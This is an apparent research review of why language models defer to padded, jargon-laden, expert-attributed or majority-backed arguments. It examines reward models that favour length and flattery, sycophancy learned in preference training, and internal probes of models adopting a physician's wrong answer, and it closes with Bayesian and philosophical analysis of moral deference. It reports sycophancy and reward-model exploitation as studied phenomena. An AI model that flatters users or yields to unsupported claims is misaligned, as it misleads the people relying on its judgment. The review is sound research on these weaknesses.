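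By the fourth turn on one dataset, GPT-4o's agreement had risen by about 8 points with expert roles, 8 with roles of personal standing and 2 with roles of formal power. Choi and colleagues report the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, but their figures don't clearly show it. DeepSeek-R1's agreement rose by 10 to 12 points with all three kinds of role on the same dataset. On the other dataset, it rose most with roles of formal power, though it started so high that it had little room to rise.

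Choi and colleagues then took conversations between two General Public participants and changed only the second participant's label. With GPT-4o, the pair's opening verdicts matched in 91% of cases when both were labelled General Public and 65% when the second was labelled an expert. They infer that the expert label makes a participant more independent, and that the "authority" prevails because it holds its position while the other participant is flexible.

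In the controlled test, General Public showed little sign of yielding more to an expert than to an equal. By the last turn, GPT-4o's General Public agreed with another General Public's initial verdict in 97.5% of cases and with an expert's in 70.0%. The gap partly reflects how often each pair agreed at the start, but agreement also rose slightly less with the expert. The study is therefore better evidence of how a title changes the model that holds it than of how authority persuades others. Because it covers only two models, it also can't show whether biased judges are easier to persuade.

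### Cues and roles

The table brings together the evidence on each cue. "Untested" means that no experiment covered so far isolates the cue in that setting.

| Cue | Judge model | Target model, factual questions | Target model, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Some judges favour longer text, others don't | Raised one small model's persuasion rate by 16 points | Untested |
| Hedged wording | Most judges mark it down | Persuades least | "Maybe" persuades less than "probably" |
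| Numbered premises | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Technical terms | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Expert or cited source | Changed up to 24 points more verdicts than a rerun | Nine experts had 20 to 24 points more influence than nine models | The same comparison gave 25 points |
| Majority | Changed 13 to 31 points more verdicts than a rerun | Six wrong peers cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 15.5 points | "Some people have suggested" had little effect on several models |

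Hedging fits the hypothesis across cues, since it weakens a message both when a model is judging and when it is being persuaded. The results for experts and majorities fit less well. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a claimed majority changed more verdicts than an invented source in four of six judges, while Kim and Flanigan found that expert cues moved models more than majority cues. But an invented book is a weaker authority than a panel of "leading experts", so which cue is stronger may depend on the wording. The table also combines results from different models, so it can't be used to test the hypothesis across models.

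### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same models the same moral arguments in both roles. It would need several hundred disputes like the nurse's, each with one argument for blaming the person and one for excusing them. Each argument would have matched versions: plain, padded, assertive, syllogistic, attributed to an ethicist and attributed to a majority.

As a judge, the model would read the two opposing arguments in both orders and say which was better. The judge effect of a cue would be how much more often the model chose an argument with the cue than without it. As a target, the model would give its own verdict, and a user would then send the opposing argument with or without the cue. The target effect would be the difference in persuasion rate between the two versions. Running the plain versions again would give a noise floor for each role.

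The researcher would then rank the *n* models by the judge effect of one cue and by its target effect. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

To test the hypothesis across cues, the researcher would instead rank the five cues within each model and then average the correlations over models, because five cues are too few to give a reliable correlation for any one model.

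A positive correlation across models could come from differences in general ability. If the two roles share a specific weakness, a model's bias towards padding as a judge should predict how much padding sways it as a target better than it predicts how much a majority sways it. If the bias doesn't transfer, it would help to test the target with its earlier verdict removed from the conversation, and separately with the user presenting both sides.

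The number of models would limit how precisely the correlation could be estimated. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9 with 10 models, 0.05 to 0.8 with 20, and 0.2 to 0.7 with 40. Versions of one model would add less information than unrelated models.

The models also have to differ enough to rank. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), three recent models scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on deference in judgments of fault, where 0.5 means the user's perspective makes no difference. A ranking of models that close together would mostly reflect noise. The researcher should therefore split the disputes into two halves and check that the models rank similarly in both halves within each role. If the rankings differ between halves, a low correlation between the roles wouldn't count against the hypothesis.

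## Where does the reliance on surface cues come from?

In *pretraining*, a language model learns from a large collection of text, mostly by predicting the next word. Developers then usually train it on example conversations. After that usually comes *preference training*, which uses judgments by people or other models about which of its answers are better. A model could learn to rely on persuasion cues during pretraining or preference training.

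In pretraining text, experts are probably right more often than strangers, and people who know a subject tend to give more detail and sound more confident. A model that learns to predict such text may learn these patterns. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that models represent validity and truth in related ways. In preference training, a rater with little time may pick the answer that is longer or neater, or that agrees with the user, and the model then learns to write more answers like it.

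| | If pretraining is the source | If preference training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | The cue already sways the model | The cue has little effect |
| Strongest cues | Those that go with accuracy in ordinary text, such as an expert's name | Those that raters reward, such as length and agreement |
| Changing the preference data | Has little effect | Strengthens or weakens the cue |

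The two explanations are compatible, and different cues may have different sources.

### From a small preference to longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the role of length at each step of preference training. In WebGPT, a dataset of questions that need long answers, human raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. This slight preference may be sensible, since longer answers often contain more information.

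The next step is to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *R* so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters prefer:

P(raters prefer answer 1) = logistic(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>)

If the reward model could detect only which answer was longer, it would best fit the WebGPT choices by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or about 0.23.

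The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Even if raters choose the longer answer only 56% of the time, this simple reward model would give it a higher score *every* time. Training would therefore push the language model toward longer answers, limited only by a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing.

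Real reward models can detect more than length, but the ones Singhal and colleagues trained still depended heavily on it. The table also covers Stack, a set of technical questions labeled by upvotes, and RLCD, a set of conversations labeled automatically.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data (% of pairs) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
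| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |

On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for all but about 2% of the rise in reward. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. When a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model kept the lengths closer, 15% of the rise came from something other than length.

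Raters' 56% preference for longer answers could produce a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward because the reward models learned little from most of the pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence about each pair during training and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. Raters had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs where a model was confidently right, and the shorter one where it was confidently wrong.

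Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance in the data had caused the correlation. But the WebGPT reward model then predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, so without the length cue it had learned almost nothing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, perhaps because length was correlated with other features that the reward model scored highly.

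In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while the one trained with the ordinary reward model beat it in 58%. On the other two datasets, the formula did about as well as the reward model. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer texts than training with the formula did, yet these won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length apparently changed something else about the answers too.

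### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the same kind of exaggeration in five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. In one jargon example, the claim that exercise helps with blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared the two versions in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

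On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the signs also differ, meaning that people slightly disliked the features the reward model favoured.

Lists were an exception, because people liked them too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The pairs were also imperfectly matched. The published example of a padded answer adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, so a preference for it may not be length bias.

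Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from the preference data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. As with length on WebGPT, a small imbalance in the data accompanied a much stronger preference in the model. Annotators may have chosen the technical answers because they were better, since people who know medicine use medical terms. The matched pairs removed most of that difference in quality, but the reward models still favoured the jargon.

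To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and for agreeing with the user. So preference data can weaken a reliance on jargon, but this doesn't prove that such data created it. A reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model and may keep associations from pretraining. A researcher could separate the two sources by training two reward models from the same pretrained model, one on data in which answers with jargon usually win and one on data in which they usually lose.

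### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that human raters encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but the raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

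Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model, or reward model, behind Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer higher than a truthful one 95% of the time when the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining the mistake. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar preference model. When the truthful answer explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

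Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. As Claude 2's preference training went on, it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, picking from more answers made the chosen one less likely to repeat a user's mistake. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when preference training began, so that training can't be the only source. The earlier sycophancy could have come from pretraining, the example conversations or both.

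*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and two other preference datasets. A model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

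| Difference (percentage points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But even if raters choose well, a reward model could learn to reward agreement if users are usually right in the training data, and then also reward it when users are wrong.

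The moral rows are more troubling for Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Each of these rows may include just over 100 pairs, which would give the +23.4 a margin of error of about 13 points. The results also depend on the grader's view of which moral claims are invalid.

Raters favoured agreement more when users seemed closed to disagreement. In a separate test of 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% with such users, compared with 14.0% with users who welcomed disagreement. We would expect this pattern if models had learned it from raters, but they could also have learned it from pretraining text, because people humour those who don't want to hear objections.

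Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited these datasets without training models on them, but they did run a training experiment with automated judges. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that favoured it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. Preference training can therefore create a small amount of sycophancy even when nobody asks for it. With 20 randomly chosen values, however, the effect went in both directions.

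### Writing long answers and yielding to long arguments

A model that has learned to write long answers is not necessarily persuaded by long arguments. Preference training rewards the model for what it writes, so a reward for length teaches it to lengthen its own answers, but need not change how it responds to long texts it reads. The reward model, which is usually a separate model, learns to score long texts highly. That bias explains why the reward model would be a poor judge, but the chatbot it trains may not share the bias.

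A model that learns to side with users is learning to yield to them, so the evidence on sycophancy bears directly on whether users can persuade it. The evidence on length is relevant only if learning to write long answers also makes a model more easily swayed by long arguments.

Some evidence suggests such a link. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. A change in how the models write therefore made them yield more to users, though that isn't the same as being persuaded by warm messages. Gemini 3 Pro's preference for fewer arguments in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases could also be a preference for its own style, but that is only one model.

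General-purpose models also seem to favor flattery when they act as judges. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. Such models also often flatter users in their own answers. The flattery in the tests was aimed at the person asking the question, so this result doesn't show that a model would give way to someone who flattered it.

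A researcher could use the length formula from *A Long Way to Go* to test directly whether learning to write long answers makes a model more easily swayed by long arguments. The researcher would train one copy of a model to write long answers and another to write short ones. Both copies would judge the nurse and several hundred people in similar disputes, then read either a plain or a padded argument against their own verdict. If padding raised the persuasion rate more in the copy trained to write long answers, the answer would be yes. The researcher should also check that both copies still answer ordinary questions equally well, since a model damaged by training may be easier to persuade of anything.

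### What models may learn from ordinary text

Models can follow a user's opinion without preference training. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, three of the seven models (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) had no training in following instructions. All three gave the user's wrong answer more than half of the time, while random guessing among four options would produce it about a quarter of the time. This is a rougher comparison than the most direct test of pretraining's role, which compares a *base model* (one that has had only pretraining) with a later version of the same model.

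Expertise had a different pattern. Describing another person as advanced instead of a beginner raised agreement in all four models with instruction training. In the three without it, agreement rose by 2 points in one, barely changed in another and fell by 6 points in the third. This counts against the idea that pretraining alone makes models defer to expertise. But those three models are older and weaker, and may have copied the last answer mentioned. Models may also learn the association in pretraining but need later training to show it.

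If the pretraining explanation is right, references and a scientific tone should also make a text more convincing to a model, because they often accompany accuracy. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested this with passages from real web pages. A model read two passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", on a disputed question such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and had to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave the answer that passage supported.

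Adding scientific references, more information or greater confidence to a passage had no effect or a negative one, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Relevance to the question mattered much more. An opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though it added no evidence. Adding one sentence that made the passage's position obvious also raised it substantially. Similarly, one extra statement of the conclusion strongly affected Qwen in the experiments with filler.

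These results fit neither explanation well, since raters presumably also reward detail and references, but they don't rule either out. Wan and colleagues had another model rewrite the passages, sometimes changing the whole text, so a rewrite that made the tone more objective could also have removed relevant content. All five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, had been trained further after pretraining, so the study can't isolate what they learned in pretraining.

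Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so they were a poor guide to which passages would sway the models' answers.

### Where the physician's answer takes over

Joswin and colleagues looked inside three models for the point where a physician's wrong answer overrides the right one. Wrong endorsements had misled the models more when the endorser ranked higher. No prompt mentioned a ranking, so the models must have learned one in training.

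A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They looked for the first layer from which the physician's answer stayed at least 5 percentage points more probable than the correct one. This was layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 29 in Qwen3 8B. In Gemma, the probabilities before that layer were about the same as without a hint, and then the probability of the physician's answer rose sharply. When the endorser was lower-ranking, the endorsed answer didn't overtake the correct one.

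Whenever a model ends up giving the physician's answer, that answer has to become the top-ranked one at some layer, so a crossover is expected. Its suddenness and late position are more informative. But the hint could have had effects in earlier layers that the logit lens can't detect, because the model may not yet have represented its answer as a letter.

To find out what happened to the correct answer, Joswin and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. They trained the probes to identify the correct letter in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs in which the physician endorsed a wrong answer. On questions where Gemma adopted the wrong answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions where it did not, their accuracy remained almost perfect. Joswin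 and colleagues conclude that the hint had caused "genuine erasure" of the correct answer.

A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the letter the model was about to give. Suppose the correct answer is C and the physician's hint is B. Without the hint, the model is about to answer C, so a probe that reports C could be detecting either the correct answer or the model's coming reply. With the hint, the model is about to answer B, so a probe that detects the coming reply will report B and be marked wrong, even if the model still represents C as correct elsewhere. This would also explain why accuracy fell so far below chance, and why it stayed high when the model resisted the hint.

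The order of the prompt is another reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone. These models process text from left to right, and the hint came after the question and the options, so it couldn't change the activations for the words of the question. Anything the model had worked out while reading those words was still there, and the hint could affect only how the model used it later.

One of the published examples suggests that a model can still have the relevant knowledge when a hint sways its answer. When Gemma reasoned in writing about a patient with untreated diabetes, it correctly worked out the expected urine values with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted those values. In other examples, the reasoning itself changed. Qwen attributed a caramel-like smell to the wrong disease, which made the physician's answer seem right.

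A better test would be to train new probes on runs *with* hints, using questions where the endorsed letter gives no clue to the correct one. If these probes could identify the correct answer, the hint would have changed the model's response without erasing the correct answer from its internal state. If they failed, erasure would be more plausible, though the model might still store the answer in a form or place that the probes couldn't read.

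Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the hint's effect. For each question, they subtracted the activations without a hint from those with the physician's hint, then added the difference to a run without a hint. At the layer where the physician's answer had taken over, this flipped 63 to 82% of the answers that the real hint had flipped. This is less surprising given that adding the difference simply recreates the hinted run's activations at that point. Adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect. The models therefore don't seem to have one general signal for trusting a physician at this layer, although Mammen and colleagues had some success with an average vector based on experts' and students' writing styles.

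None of this shows when the models learned to rank physicians above students. Pretraining is a plausible source, since medical text describes those ranks and raters would seldom compare answers that differ in this way. But all three models had also been through later training. The researchers could run the same test on the base versions, which are public, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the four letters. If the base version of Llama already followed the physician more than the student, the ranking began before preference training, though that training might have made the model more deferential.

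## When is it reasonable for a model to defer to moral experts or majorities?

It is often sensible for a model to trust physicians more than students on medical questions, wherever it learned to do so. It is less clear how much an expert's or a majority's opinion should count on a moral question.

In *On a Razor's Edge*, the philosopher Walton (2014) explains that an appeal to expert opinion, in its basic form, concludes that a claim is true because an expert in the subject asserts it. Walton treats such arguments as *defeasible*, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now, but new information can overturn it. He tests them with six questions, applied here to the professor of medical ethics who defends the nurse by arguing that people are free to take better-paid work.

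| Walton's question | Applied to the professor |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | The professor has no name, so the model can't check. |
| Is the source an expert in the right field? | Partly. The dispute involves a nurse, but it is about a promise between colleagues rather than the care of patients. |
| What exactly did the source assert? | Perhaps only that nurses in general may take better-paid work. |
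| Is the source trustworthy? | The professor might be a friend of the nurse. |
| Do other experts agree? | Many ethicists would probably say that the promise matters. |
| Does the source have evidence? | The only reason offered ignores the promise. |

The last answer weakens the case for deferring to the professor the most. A professor who knew about the promise would presumably have mentioned it, so this professor either hadn't heard the whole story or reasoned badly. A professor who gave no reason might deserve more trust, because the model could at least suppose that a good reason existed.

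Walton notes that failing to name the expert is one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to authority. He says that asking some of his questions for testing such appeals is enough to suspend the argument, while others suspend it only if the questioner has evidence. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls his questions useful but fairly unsystematic. They also don't determine how much a model should change its view when it has only partial answers, which is easier to work out with probabilities.

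### How much is an expert's opinion worth?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows the facts of the case and gives a 30% probability to the claim that the nurse did nothing wrong. An ethicist affirms claims like this 80% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. If the ethicist affirms this one, Bayes' rule gives

P(nothing wrong | ethicist affirms) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53

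A model that has to choose a verdict should now excuse the nurse, but only narrowly. The testimony's strength is its *likelihood ratio*, 0.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.7, which multiplies the odds that she did nothing wrong. Expert testimony can be much weaker. Mizrahi, a critic whom Walton discusses, argues that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. An ethicist who affirmed 55% of true claims and 50% of false ones would raise the probability that she did nothing wrong from 30% to only 32%.

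The model usually has only the user's word that the ethicist exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user would invent a supportive ethicist whether or not the claim is true. The model would then receive this message 90% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) and 65% of the time if it is false (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5). The likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and the probability that the claim is true rises only to 37%.

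Even an accurate quotation from a real ethicist can be weak evidence, because the user may have chosen whom to quote. A user who asks three ethicists will find at least one supporter 99% of the time if the claim is true and 66% of the time if it is false. A quotation from that supporter alone is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a quotation from an ethicist who may not exist.

| What the model hears, and how it came about | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she did nothing wrong |
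|---|---|---|
| No expert | 1 | 30% |
| One real ethicist, reported honestly | 2.7 | 53% |
| One ethicist, 50% chance of invention | 1.4 | 37% |
| One supporter, picked from three ethicists | 1.5 | 39% |
| Nine ethicists who judged independently | 6,800 | 99.97% |
| Nine ethicists who all repeat one colleague's view | 2.7 | 53% |
| Nine ethicists, 10% chance that they all repeat one view | 6.7 | 74% |

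Nine ethicists who took their view from the same colleague provide no more evidence than that colleague alone. The last row may be more surprising, since even a 10% chance of a shared source removes most of the evidence the other eight would add. Nine independent ethicists would all affirm a true claim only 13% of the time, because each misses one true claim in five, and they would almost never all affirm a false one. If all nine do affirm a false claim, a shared source is by far the most likely explanation.

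By the same reasoning, a crowd of people who are each barely better than chance can be stronger evidence than an ethicist. If 100 strangers decide independently, each with a 55% chance of judging the nurse correctly, and 60 excuse her while 40 blame her, the likelihood ratio is (0.55 ÷ 0.45)<sup>20</sup>, or about 55. That raises the probability that she did nothing wrong from 30% to 96%.

People in real crowds seldom judge independently. Commenters on a forum read one another's verdicts, and people from one culture may share a prejudice. When someone writes "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", those people probably all heard the story from the writer. If the writer left something out, asking more friends would not fix the omission.

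### Does deference cost moral understanding?

These calculations treat moral testimony like any other kind. Some philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on it even when the source is reliable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses *pure moral testimony*, a moral claim made without supporting reasons. It seems odd to ask a friend whether eating animals is wrong and simply believe the answer, though few people would object to taking the friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

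Hills explains the oddity by arguing that the listener doesn't gain *moral understanding*, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Someone with this understanding can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case for the right reason. Like swimming, this takes practice, so one person usually can't pass it to another by assertion. Understanding also matters for what Hills calls morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right acts rightly, but in Hills's view his act lacks this worth. Nickel (2001), in *Moral Testimony and its Authority*, similarly argues that morality requires people to act from an understanding of moral claims, which puts moral limits on relying on others.

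Hills thinks trusting testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, because someone whose own judgment is biased or poor may do better to follow a reliable adviser. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony yields only knowledge, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can also help produce understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

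*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral testimony poses a special problem. In one example, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to rely on the friend, since it is in their own interest to think the request is fair. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, much as an experienced docter is better at reading X-rays. Hills would call this advice, which a person weighs critically, rather than testimony, which a person simply believes. Sliwa replies that people who distrust their own judgment may need to stop deliberating, because more reflection could let the bias back in.

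Sliwa argues that when moral deference seems odd, the fault lies in something other than the deference. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is at fault for not knowing the answer, but since he doesn't know, he is right to ask. A woman who takes one friend's word that eating meat is wrong makes a different mistake, because equally reliable friends would have told her the opposite. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later. Sliwa gives a non-moral example of each fault. For instance, the owner of a painting can't settle whether it is a real Monet by trusting one expert when the experts disagree.

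In *Moral Deference*, Enoch goes further than Sliwa. He argues that, other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes *requires* them to defer to a moral expert.

Moral experts may be hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but as Sliwa recounts, Sarah McGrath argues that there is no comparable way to check a person's moral judgment, because we can only compare it with our own moral reasoning. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents doubts about moral expertise as a puzzle for philosophers who believe in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer.

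Sliwa has two main replies to the objection that moral judgments can't be independently checked. First, the problem applies equally to a person's own moral judgment, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer their own view. Second, we rely on mathematicians even though we can check their work only by doing more mathematics or trusting other mathematicians. In her view, the listener needs only some reason to think the speaker is reliable on the question, such as a history of sensible answers to related questions. Davia and Palmira's *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another answer to McGrath's puzzle. It argues that people are suspicious of moral deference because they are suspicious of deferring to a peer, meaning someone no better placed to judge than they are.

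Sliwa's first reply is a good objection to a general rule of trusting one's own judgment, but it helps less when a model must choose between two ethicists who disagree, or when it knows nothing about the one ethicist a user mentions.

It is also unclear whether Hills's objection applies to a model, since a model's answers may not be the kind of thing that can have moral worth, but the objection does apply to the model's users. Someone who asks a model who was wrong in a family quarrel, and gets a verdict the model took from an unnamed ethicist, is receiving pure moral testimony at second hand. If the model explains its verdict, the user can assess the explanation.

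Most of the abilities on Hills's list are also easy to test. After an ethicist has persuaded a model to excuse the nurse, a researcher could ask it whether the same reason applies to a babysitter who cancels on a family to take a better-paid job that evening. If the model can't say, it has adopted the verdict without understanding the reason for it.

### Facts, applications and principles

How much a model should defer also depends on what the expert is supposed to settle. An ethicist who defends the nurse might rely on any of these claims:

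| What the claim settles | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact about the case | By Friday evening, the colleague had found someone else for the shift. |
| What a principle implies | A promise to cover a shift stops binding once the other person no longer needs cover. |
| Which principle is right | Breaking a promise is wrong only if it does more harm than good. |

A model should trust people on factual questions when they are in a position to know the answer. For example, a ward manager is a better source than a professor on who worked which shift.

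Sliwa's most convincing examples concern what a principle implies. The couple planning the wedding already accept that they should be fair but need help to see what fairness requires. An ethicist who has worked through many cases about promises could plausibly help in the same way. Even here, a professorship is uncertain evidence that someone can give this help. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes how philosophers defend the reliability of their trained intuitions by comparing themselves to mathematicians and physicists. The comparison assumes that training in philosophy improves moral judgment the way training in physics improves judgments about physics.

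Deference is hardest to justify when the model is choosing between moral principles. Singh points out that moral philosophers disagree about general theories such as utilitarianism as well as particular issues such as abortion. If half of all ethicists would affirm a principle whether or not it was true, one ethicist's support would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's confidence in the principle. Sliwa accepts that a person would not be justified in becoming a consequentialist on someone else's word, because the question is so controversial. Cholbi adds that the conditions for counting as a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant might therefore choose different experts, and neither could use those experts to settle which theory is right without assuming part of the answer.

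The three kinds of claim aren't always easy to separate. Sliwa doubts there is a sharp line between learning how to apply a norm and accepting a new one. For example, a person who learns enough exceptions to the rule about promises has arguably adopted a different rule.

If the ethicist gives only a verdict, the model can't tell which kind of claim the ethicist had in mind. A sensible reply would say that the nurse did wrong unless her colleague no longer needed her, and that it would help to know the ethicist's reason. This follows Walton's advice to question experts before accepting or rejecting what they say. Many of the experiments on experts and majorities ruled out such a reply by asking for a letter, a number or a yes or no.

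### Were the models wrong to yield?

Bajaj and Tiganj told models that nine experts disagreed with them, but not that the experts' answers had been drawn at random. In ordinary life, nine experts who agree are usually right more often than nine friends who agree. A model that was unsure of its answer could therefore reasonably switch, and it made sense to follow the experts more than the friends. For the same reason, a ratio of helpful to harmful compliance near 1, as in Kim and Flanigan's moral results, does not by itself show that a model is irrational.

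But a model should also consider whether a report is credible. Sliwa imagines a normally reliable doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. The patient has other evidence about cyanide and would be irrational to swallow it. Many ETHICS items are about as clear-cut. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that a man deserves leniency for killing only two people, and a user claims that nine experts say he does. If there is a 10% chance that the user would invent such a panel whether or not he does, and real experts are as accurate as the ethicist above, the probability should rise only to about 2%, because the report is far more likely to be false than the experts are to be right.

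Users can be wrong about what experts said, which limits how far any claimed panel should move a model. If there is even a 1% chance that a user would cite the same panel for an answer that was wrong, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however many experts the user mentions. Llama was right to give nine experts some weight on BoolQ, but multiplying the odds of their answer by nearly 3,000 makes sense only if users almost never invent or misreport their sources.

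An expert's opinion may reflect knowledge that the message leaves out, so deferring to it can be reasonable. Padding and repetition give a model no comparable reason to defer. Length might be a useful clue for a reader who could see only an argument's length, since knowledgeable people often write more, but a model that has the text can assess the reasons directly. If one speaker states a conclusion ten times, the statements all come from the same source and should count as one. By these standards, Qwen2.5-7B had no good reason to accept more wrong answers when the persuader's message came with random tokens or an extra copy of the conclusion.

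### Yielding when unsure

If models use other people's answers as evidence, they should yield more often when they are unsure of their own. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with seven models on questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and measured how much the answers varied. If *p*<sub>a</sub> is the share of runs in which the model chose answer *a*, its uncertainty is the entropy

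*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>a</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>a</sub>

This is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two.

In the main test, the model chose from four options, one of them correct. The next message added a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one. The table shows how often the model switched on two of the four question sets.

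| Switched to the new answer (%) | Economics, *H* = 0 | Economics, *H* > 0 | Diagnosis, *H* = 0 | Diagnosis, *H* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
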